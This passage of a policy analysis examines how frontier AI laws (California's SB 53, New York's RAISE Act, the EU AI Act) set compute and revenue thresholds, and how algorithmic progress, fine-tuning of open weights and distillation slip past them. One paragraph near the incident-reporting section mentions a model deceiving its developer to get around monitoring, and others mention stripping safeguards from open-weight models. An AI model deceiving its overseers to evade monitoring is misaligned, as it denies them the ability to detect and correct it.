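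A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few frontier developers. In case dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, they consider extending similar rules to those companies, restricting the use or possession of models, and strengthening critical infrastructure, but they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to how the remaining risks should be regulated.

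More recent proposals combine spending with revenue and compute. Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the spending test, because the company would be covered anyway and the test would put younger rivals under the same duties, but that isn't a reason to think the test is bad.

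Massachusetts has considered similar thresholds. The Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* used the plain $500 million revenue test, but *Amendment #166 to H5562* would count only revenue from AI, with $1 billion in research spending as an alternative test. In early September 2026, a proposal before the state senate would also have required independent evaluations every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and safety groups supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

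The table shows when each test would give Elm the fuller duties, assuming that each rule had been in force throughout.

| Test | Source | When it would cover Elm |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in AI research and development, last year or planned this year | Ball and Ramakrishnan | January 2027 |
| More than 10^26 operations | SB 53 on July 8, 2025 | March 2027, when training starts |
| A trained frontier model and more than $100 million in training compute costs | New York's original RAISE Act | By the end of training in 2027 |
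| More than 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Anthropic | During 2027, or January 2028 if the previous year's spending counts |
| More than 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development in the previous year | Massachusetts Legislature | January 2028 |
| More than 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Federal FRONTIER Act | 2028 at the earliest |
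| More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in total revenue in the previous year | California, New York and Illinois | January 2029 |

Lowering the revenue threshold alone would do little to cover Elm. Its $30 million in 2027 sales would also have been below SB 53's earlier $100 million figure.

A $1 billion spending test would still miss some frontier developers. If a company bought the same $300 million training run as Elm and spent little on anything else, New York's original test would cover it but the research-spending tests would not. Compute costs can be hard to measure, though. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* points out that a developer near the threshold would need to know the market price of compute. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected to a $100 million compute-cost test, which it attributed to SB 53, arguing that prices keep changing and that the test might leave out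 smaller models that pose real risks.

Revenue is easier to administer than AI research spending. The July version of SB 53 told the Attorney General to prefer definitions that were simple, that developers could apply in advance, and that outsiders could verify. A company can work out its previous year's revenue in January and know its tier for the whole year, whereas accountants can argue about what counts as AI research. Outsiders can't easily check either figure at a private company. An either-or test like the one in Massachusetts would keep most of the revenue test's simplicity and cover Elm a year earlier. Counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover Elm another year earlier.

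## What does a training-compute threshold miss?

Almost all the revenue and spending tests apply only to developers that have already crossed a compute threshold. If a company can build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a better financial test won't bring it under the state laws.

The threshold is older than those laws. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as a trigger in October 2023. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the order's drafters intended the figure to last only until the Secretary of Commerce set another. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois then put the same number into law.

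### Estimating training compute

The six-operations rule of thumb can be written more exactly as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process each token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter.

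A model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just above the EU line and about eight times below the American one. To reach 10^26 with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 420 billion active parameters.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their weights on any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the larger model, V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations using active parameters, 3% below the EU line. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26, well over the state line.

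The formula covers the initial training run. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must write practice answers before learning from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to write each answer, another to compare the model with a reference copy, and the usual training compute. That comes to about ten operations per active parameter per token instead of six. At this rate, about 600 billion tokens of practice would have taken V4-Pro over the EU threshold.

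Kimi K3 is harder to place because there appears to be no published token count or compute estimate. Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model in July 2026 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that within hours it was ahead of every closed model on a blind coding leaderboard. The model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so by the formula, initial training would pass the EU line at about 16 trillion tokens and the state line at about 160 trillion. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous generation (*Kimi K2*, 2025). If it used as many for K3 as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, training compute would be about 2 × 10^25 operations.

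Reinforcement learning probably didn't bring K3's training compute up to 10^26 operations. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, while training and testing the model. To reach the threshold, each sandbox would have had to yield about 1.5 million tokens of practice, more than K3 can take in at once. This is a rough check, since some practice doesn't need a sandbox.

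| Model | Training compute | Basis | EU line (10^25) | State line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high precision | Above | Above |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative | Above | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Above | Below |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No published estimate; about 2 × 10^25 with 33 trillion tokens | Formula | Probably above | Probably below |
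| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning | Formula | Just below or just above | Below |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 3.0 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning | Formula | Below | Below |

The table's estimates for closed models are less reliable than they look. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

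Epoch's list also ends in mid-2025, so it has no figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that these models had the two highest scores on Epoch's capability index in September 2026. Both are probably above the state threshold, but that is a guess based on how fast the largest training runs have grown.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier, yet the newer model does far better on a standard test of knowledge. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of K2, which is a year older.

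Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every eight months. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 × (1/2)^(t/8)

operations after t months. It falls to 10^25 when t = 8 × log₂(10), or about 27 months. If a developer needed 10^26 operations for some dangerous capability when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, another could reach it in March 2028 with a tenth of the compute, and would owe nothing under the state laws.

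The eight-month rate is an assumption taken from a 2024 study, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses as its point of comparison. Other recent estimates differ enormously. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets a slow rate by holding data and model size fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range from earlier research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post that compares several figures, quotes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Researcher Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), also counts training after the initial run. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

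| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 59 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 operations | 2.2 times | 34 months |
| Eight-month halving | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
| Amodei | 4 times | 20 months |
| Ho's best guess (80% interval) | 10 times (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
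| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

These figures partly measure different things. MIRI's tracks the least training compute yet used to reach each level of capability. This is the closest to what regulators need to know when setting a threshold, because the danger is that someone will reach that level with little compute. But this kind of estimate is also the noisiest. Ho points out that researchers fit such trends to a handful of models, and that some of the trends imply absurd gains of 30,000 times a year. He also concedes that one of his own papers, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods, may have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

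*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect capabilities to reach models below the threshold more slowly. It attributes most of the measured efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and data, and the benefits of both grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, the newer architecture was 6 times as efficient as the older one at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If later improvements follow the same pattern, developers with little compute will gain less from them than frontier developers. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying the results to models near the legal thresholds requires a very long extrapolation. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress, and distillation, which can be even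 cheaper.

Even the slow estimates are a problem for a number that never changes. The fast ones would make it obsolete within a year.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The state laws count reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving work from the initial run to a later stage. But it can get more capability per operation by concentrating on the later stage. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company scaled up later training on a smaller model, and GPT-5 very likely took less total compute than GPT-4.5. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5 was below the states' threshold even though it was OpenAI's best model at the time.

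*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gain of about a year's progress, although GPT-5 was trained with less compute. Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, scored 2.51. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.47, although Epoch thinks the small models in that series probably fall below even the EU threshold.

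SB 53 requires a release report only for a new frontier model. Had the law been in force, OpenAI could probably have released GPT-5 without one, even though the company's revenue was far above $500 million. A compute threshold can therefore miss the best model of a company assumed to be covered. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. The gap may therefore have been temporary at OpenAI, but laboratories with less compute can still use the same approach.

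Part of the gain in those scores came from computation during use, which doesn't count as training. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can let it write more, or run many copies and keep the best result. The model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning on one problem takes about 10^17, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. A group with a downloaded copy could use a thousand times as much compute on each problem as the developer did in its safety tests, and this would still be a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

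Caputo argues that lawyers would have to stretch the EU Act's phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far" to include the compute a model uses for reasoning. Redrafting the law to include it would also be difficult in practice, because nobody knows at release how much compute future users will need. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when some researchers thought that larger initial training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. Developers have kept scaling up initial training since then, so the argument about reasoning has held up better than the argument about the limits of larger runs.

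### The same line catches more models every year

Rising spending on compute has the opposite effect. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If its training compute grew at that rate, Cedar, the invented profitable company with a model at 6 × 10^25 operations, would cross the state threshold in about four months. Dogwood, the startup at 4 × 10^24, would take two years, assuming it could raise the money.

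Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread below it much as they had been since 2010. Its median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gave about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gave 80 and 528.

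So far the forecast looks too high. CSIS could find only three such models in May 2026, fewer than the conservative scenario's figure for seven months later, and there appears to be no newer public count. OpenAI's shift to smaller models with more reinforcement learning may explain part of the shortfall. Secrecy probably explains some of it too, because the forecast covers only publicly known models whose compute can be estimated. Epoch also counts all versions built on one initial run as a single model. Over 200 models by 2030 is still possible, since most of the projected growth comes late.

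*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower line of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts count models, and a few rich developers could account for most of them, so more models above the line may not mean many more covered companies.

Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that regulators must lower their thresholds as algorithms improve. The disagreement is about what a threshold is for. If legislators want to follow the few developers doing something new, the threshold should rise, because a fixed one will eventually cover models that are years behind. If they want to know about any model that could help a novice make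 a biological weapon, it should fall, because that help is no less dangerous when better models exist. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits the second aim better. But *The Closing Window* also considers a future in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work then, because no disclosure law could sensibly cover everyone who owns such a chip.

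### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they are easy to apply, not that compute measures danger. Developers know the figure in advance, and very large runs need chips and electricity that regulators can track. Caputo criticizes the thresholds but credits them with keeping regulation on a few well-resourced companies and off ordinary users. More compute also tends to produce a better model when the methods are the same. These are reasons to use compute as a first filter, as the California Report recommended.

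A filter that makes some mistakes is acceptable if somebody checks afterwards. The three state laws provide no such check for models below the compute threshold, however strong the evidence that a model is dangerous.

Governor Newsom raised this kind of objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He was worried about smaller, specialized models, and warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The objection is weaker against a disclosure law, which isn't meant to control anything. But when a developer isn't required to publish a risk report, the public could still take the absence of one to mean that there is no serious risk.

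Specialized models are the hardest gap to close by changing the threshold. When Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 operations, it found none. A model built only to design proteins might also fall outside SB 53 no matter how much compute it used, because the law covers only general-purpose models.

### Ways to repair the threshold

The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 operations is the most direct remedy for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose capability might justify the upper tier even if its compute fell slightly short. But officials must first notice the model and gather enough evidence to act. Caputo doubts that this will work once there are many capable developers. The Commission can monitor every new OpenAI model, but it has too few staff to examine everything that might qualify, so in practice the compute threshold may decide most cases. If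 an open-weight model has already been released, designation can't recall it, though it could still force the developer to disclose what it knows.

California relies instead on a yearly review by the Department of Technology, first due by January 1, 2027. A review can take account of new evidence, whereas a threshold that falls automatically needs a schedule set in advance, and nobody knows whether that schedule should assume a 1.6-fold or a 60-fold fall each year. But the department can only recommend changes. If it recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature agrees that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, with an eight-month halving time, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect would need about 1.25 × 10^25. At Ho's best guess it would need 10^24, and a new state threshold copied from the EU's would already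 be too high.

A law could instead apply when tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. This would cover gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, as well as specialized models, because it wouldn't matter how the developer got there. The EU Act already does this in principle, because a model can qualify through evaluations that show "high-impact capabilities". But somebody has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a developer that runs its own has a reason to test lightly or not at all. A model that fails a task with a small reasoning budget may also succeed with a larger one. Developers can train for particular tests too, which makes a score less informative about what the model can do elsewhere.

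A general capability score avoids some of the argument over which tests to use, but it could miss the models that worried Newsom. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture specialization. They found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else would get an unremarkable score. They also left out any model with results on three tests or fewer, so a new model from an obscure laboratory would have no score until somebody had run it on at least four.

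Combining the two is probably the most workable design. Developers above a low compute line would have to test their models for a short list of dangerous capabilities, and those whose models had them would owe full disclosure. Developers would still know in advance whether they had to test, and a company with a harmless model would pay only for the tests. If the line were 10^25, Cedar would have to test its model for skill at finding software vulnerabilities, a capability the state laws do not now cover. Officials would still need a power like the Commission's for models below the line. Outside evaluators would also have to check some of the test results, because a developer that reported no dangerous capability would be exempt from the rest of the law.

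## Who must disclose when open weights are modified or a model is distilled?

The duties in these laws fall mainly on the company that trains a model. Once that company publishes the weights, others can alter the model, rename it and run it for customers, and most of them don't have to disclose anything.

Suppose Alder, the invented company with $6 billion in revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, publishes that model's weights. Fir, a firm of ten people, downloads them, trains the model further on a billion tokens of its own data and puts the result online. Hazel, a cloud company, runs Fir's version for paying customers. If the model has a trillion active parameters, Fir's training takes about

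6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 operations,

or one part in 67,000 of what Alder used.

| Step | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Alder publishes the weights | Published framework; full release report with summaries of risk assessments | All the duties for models with systemic risk, even under an open-source licence |
| Fir downloads a copy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fir trains the copy further and publishes its version | Probably nothing, but the wording is ambiguous | Probably nothing, under the Commission's one-third guideline |
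| Hazel runs Fir's version for customers | Probably nothing | No duties as the model's provider |
| Somebody causes a catastrophe with Fir's version | Alder probably has to report it, if it finds out | Alder probably has to report it, if it finds out |

Publishing weights counts as an ordinary release under the state laws. The California Legislature defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so Alder must publish its release report by the day the weights go online. Its framework must explain how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, but that requirement no longer matters for a model anyone can download.

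The example assumes an open-weight model above the state threshold. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model when Moonshot published it in July 2026, was probably at about a fifth of that threshold. A firm that modifies K3 has no state duties, but the European rules for modifiers already matter.

### Whose compute counts?

California and New York define a frontier model and a frontier developer separately. A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Fir's version therefore appears to be a frontier model, because its total includes the compute Alder used. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use," enough compute to meet the threshold. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law*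 (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same two definitions.

On a narrow reading, only Fir's own 6 × 10^21 operations count, so Fir isn't a frontier developer. On a broad reading, the counting rule in the first definition also applies to the threshold in the second, so the original run counts no matter who carried it out. Fir would then be a frontier developer, and so would a student who fine-tuned Alder's model over a weekend.

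The narrow reading is probably right. The broad one would make the words "has used" nearly redundant, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would satisfy them automatically. California's legislators also said in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the California statute requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a court might decide that information about altered frontier models is one of those purposes.

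Fir has little at stake either way, because a small frontier developer's duties are light and neither state could fine it. The ambiguity matters more to a company like Cedar, which has $3 billion in revenue and no frontier model of its own. If Cedar fine-tuned Alder's model, the broad reading would make it a large frontier developer, which would have to publish a framework and could be fined for breaking the rules. The same would be true of a bank or retailer with sales above $500 million. Few companies of that size will ever train a frontier model, but many could afford to fine-tune one.

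The narrow reading also has a problem, because it can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose Cedar publishes the weights of a model it trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another company trains it further with 5 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But Cedar never trained a model above the threshold, and the second company used only half the necessary compute, so nobody would have to report on the model.

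New York's new AI office could settle this by regulation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, and it must consider input from the open-source community when it does.

### Europe's one-third guideline

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Alder's model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, or 22 trillion tokens of further training, while Fir used a billion tokens.

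A modifier that exceeded the threshold with a systemic-risk model would take on all the upper-tier duties, including notifying the Commission and doing its own assessment of systemic risk. Its technical documentation, though, would only have to describe the modification. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, and it wanted to treat those who modify large models the same as those who modify small ones. It expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present.

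A relative threshold has some odd results. A company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to modify Alder's model would be a frontier developer in California but would fall below the European guideline. In the Cedar example, the second company's 5 × 10^25 operations are far more than a third of Cedar's total, so it would be a provider in Europe but, on the narrow reading, would have no obligations in California.

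If a modifier can't learn or estimate how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, the Commission substitutes a third of its 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For Alder's model, that is one-fortieth of the real figure. Customers who plan heavy modifications therefore have a reason to prefer developers that publish their training compute.

The guidelines' main weakness is that a modification can change a model's risk greatly while using little compute. Downstream users may do this by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, which takes far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines could still cover such cases, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats one-third as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, and says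 that most fine-tuning falls below it. It also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission would probably not contact a firm that deliberately removed safeguards unless officials decided to test whether it counts as a provider.

The Commission moves responsibility for large modifications to the modifier because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, Alder has to consider versions like Fir's when it assesses its own model. This is sensible because Alder has the staff to test a lightly modified copy before release and Fir may not. But Alder can only assess the kinds of change it expects, and officials would still get no description of what Fir did.

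### The limits of the open-source exemption

The EU Act doesn't require some open-source providers to keep technical documentation for officials, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a European representative if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If Dogwood, the startup with a model at 4 × 10^24 operations, released it under a qualifying licence, only those last two duties would apply.

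The open-source exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk, so it wouldn't help Alder. The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. According to the guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if it allows only research use, requires a further licence above a certain number of users, or demands a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3 would probably fail on this ground alone. *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, reports that K3's licence requires high-revenue companies that resell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

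The exemption exists partly because the Act treats published weights, architecture and usage information as a high level of transparency in themselves. The Commission accepts that weights reveal little about training data, which is why the data summary remains compulsory. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, because weights don't reveal evaluation results either, and exempt providers can skip the technical documentation that would have included them.

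### The rule California abandoned

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had rules for every copy of a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, describes a fixed threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Below that, the result was a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy or one with its safeguards removed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* later added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

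SB 1047's threshold is almost the same as the European one-third for a model at exactly 10^26 operations, but less than a quarter of it for Alder's larger model. The two rules differ more in how they treat modifications below the threshold. SB 1047 would have required Alder to have reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives of its model, including Fir's, from causing critical harm.

That rule made somebody responsible for Fir's version, but it put a heavy burden on a company that had no control over Fir. The bill limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, but it didn't limit the duty to build safeguards in the same way. A cautious company could reasonably have decided not to publish its weights at all.

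SB 53 has no category for derivatives. Legislators could have kept one for disclosure without the liability, by asking Alder to test how its model behaves after modest changes and to summarize the results. New York's RAISE Act, as the State Senate first passed it, came close to this. It required a large developer's published protocol to describe how its tests assessed whether others could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The 2026 rewrite repealed that text. Large developers must still describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, but the new list of topics covers modification by outsiders only as a security threat to unreleased weights, not what people could do with weights the developer has published.

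### Release reports and modified copies

Alder's release report describes the model that Alder tested. Some of the safeguards in the report may depend on Alder's servers, such as filtering requests and closing the accounts of people who misuse the model, and those don't come with the downloaded weights. Fir may also have weakened the safeguards built into the weights, perhaps by accident, or trained the model in a field that Alder never examined. A hospital that reads Alder's report before buying access to Fir's version could be reassured by results that no longer hold.

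It may not even know which report to read. If Fir is neither a frontier developer nor a provider, none of these model-disclosure duties requires it to name the model it started from. Some licences require attribution, but they protect the original developer's interests, and that developer decides whether to enforce them.

Alder's report still has some value for people who use Fir's version, though it is a better guide to what a derivative can do than to what it will refuse to do. If Alder found that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon when the safeguards were off, readers should assume that derivatives can too. A useful report on an open-weight model would therefore give results for the model without its safeguards, but state law lets the developer decide whether to do so.

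### Incidents the developer can't see

Incident reporting is weakened more than release reporting. The time limit for reporting starts only when the developer discovers an incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe that one happened. Alder can watch for incidents on its own servers but not on Hazel's, so it may learn of a disaster there from news reports.

It is also unclear whether Alder must report an incident with Fir's version. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and it is arguable whether an altered copy is still Alder's. One good reason to think it can be is that catastrophic risk includes harm to which a company's deployment of a model materially contributes, and deployment includes handing the model over for modification. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York seems to have shared this view. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's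 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a developer's report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of what the developer knew. That would make little sense if developers didn't have to file such reports. But the amended act doesn't include that sentence from the memo.

A model deceiving its frontier developer to get around monitoring is the only kind of critical safety incident that could warn officials before anyone is hurt. This category would almost never cover a downloaded copy, because Alder isn't monitoring the copy and the model has no reason to deceive Alder. If Fir's version deceived Fir, that wouldn't count on the narrow reading, because Fir isn't a frontier developer.

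Both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Fir, Hazel or a victim could report one. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Voluntary reporting is better than nothing, but the company with the best evidence may also have the most to lose by reporting.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Defenders of open weights reply that this comparison leaves out the most useful kind of transparency. Anyone with the weights can test the model without the developer's permission and repeat any test whose results look doubtful. In *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly said that closed tools escape collective oversight because independent experts can't examine their inner workings, though it conceded that open ones are easier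 to alter for harmful purposes.

This is a strong reply for Alder's original model. A risk summary in a release report is a company's account of its own work, and outsiders often have little else when a model is closed. With open weights, they can check whether the model lacks a dangerous skill. They can also check Fir's version if Fir publishes it.

But outside testing starts after release, too late for a bad result to keep the weights off the internet. Nobody is required to do it, and a little-known derivative may attract no testers. Outsiders can't see a version kept on a private machine, and someone planning an attack would have good reason to keep it there. From open weights, outsiders can learn some of what a developer would disclose about its model, but not how people are using it.

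### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, because it can send a closed model many questions and train on the answers. This may transfer much of the teacher's skill at a small fraction of the cost.

The compute rules fit distillation badly. A student trained from scratch isn't a modified copy of its teacher, so the state laws don't appear to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. A model trained with 10^24 operations on the outputs of Alder's model would be at one-hundredth of the state threshold, however much it had learned from them. The European guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. They treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's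 lifecycle, which probably covers a small model that Alder distils from its own large one. The one-third guideline for other companies applies to modifications, and training a new model on the outputs of another company's model doesn't obviously count as one.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, New York's original act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million on a distilled model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have covered cheaper models from companies that were already large, which is useful because those are often the models most people use.

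New York seems to have dropped its distillation clause as a side effect of a larger bargain. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed the original act on condition that lawmakers amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version matches California's law on which models are covered. California's law had no distillation clause, so New York dropped its own, along with its cost test. There appears to be no public explanation for dropping this clause in particular.

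A few months later, distillation became a diplomatic dispute. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He described the distillation as covert and industrial in scale, and separately accused Moonshot of using export-restricted chips in Thailand. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, called the alleged conduct "IP theft and industrial espionage." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

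ComplexDiscovery reports that a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation accusations the day before and credited K3's gains to the company's own architecture. Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the new allegations, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called them "entirely unfounded." Several researchers told CNN they doubted there was enough time between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion for distillation on that scale. Kratsios wrote in his post that the government had evidence but didn't present it, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

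Even if the accusation is true, it wouldn't make K3 meet the compute thresholds in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The remedies under discussion come from trade and intellectual-property law, and they depend on whether Moonshot had permission. Safety depends more on whether the student model acquired dangerous skills without the teacher model's safeguards, which could happen just as easily with permission. A disclosure law could require every developer above a low compute threshold to say whether it trained on another model's outputs, and which model's. Officials would struggle to check the answers without the teacher company's records of who used its model, but they could pursue a false answer as a violation.

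### The White House framework

Government testing before release could fill part of this gap. It is more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers can't withdraw the weights afterwards. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

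The administration finalized a framework for this scheme in August, and early reports said it excluded open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That is a reason to leave out most open models, but a capability test would do so without exempting all of them.

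Officials may have reached the same conclusion. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in its framework once they reached frontier-level capability. The article described this as reversing, or at least softening, the exemption for American open-weight models that officials had described to companies earlier that month. As of September 10, the White House hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News (2026), so the public could not tell whether the exemption remained.

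### The case for open weights

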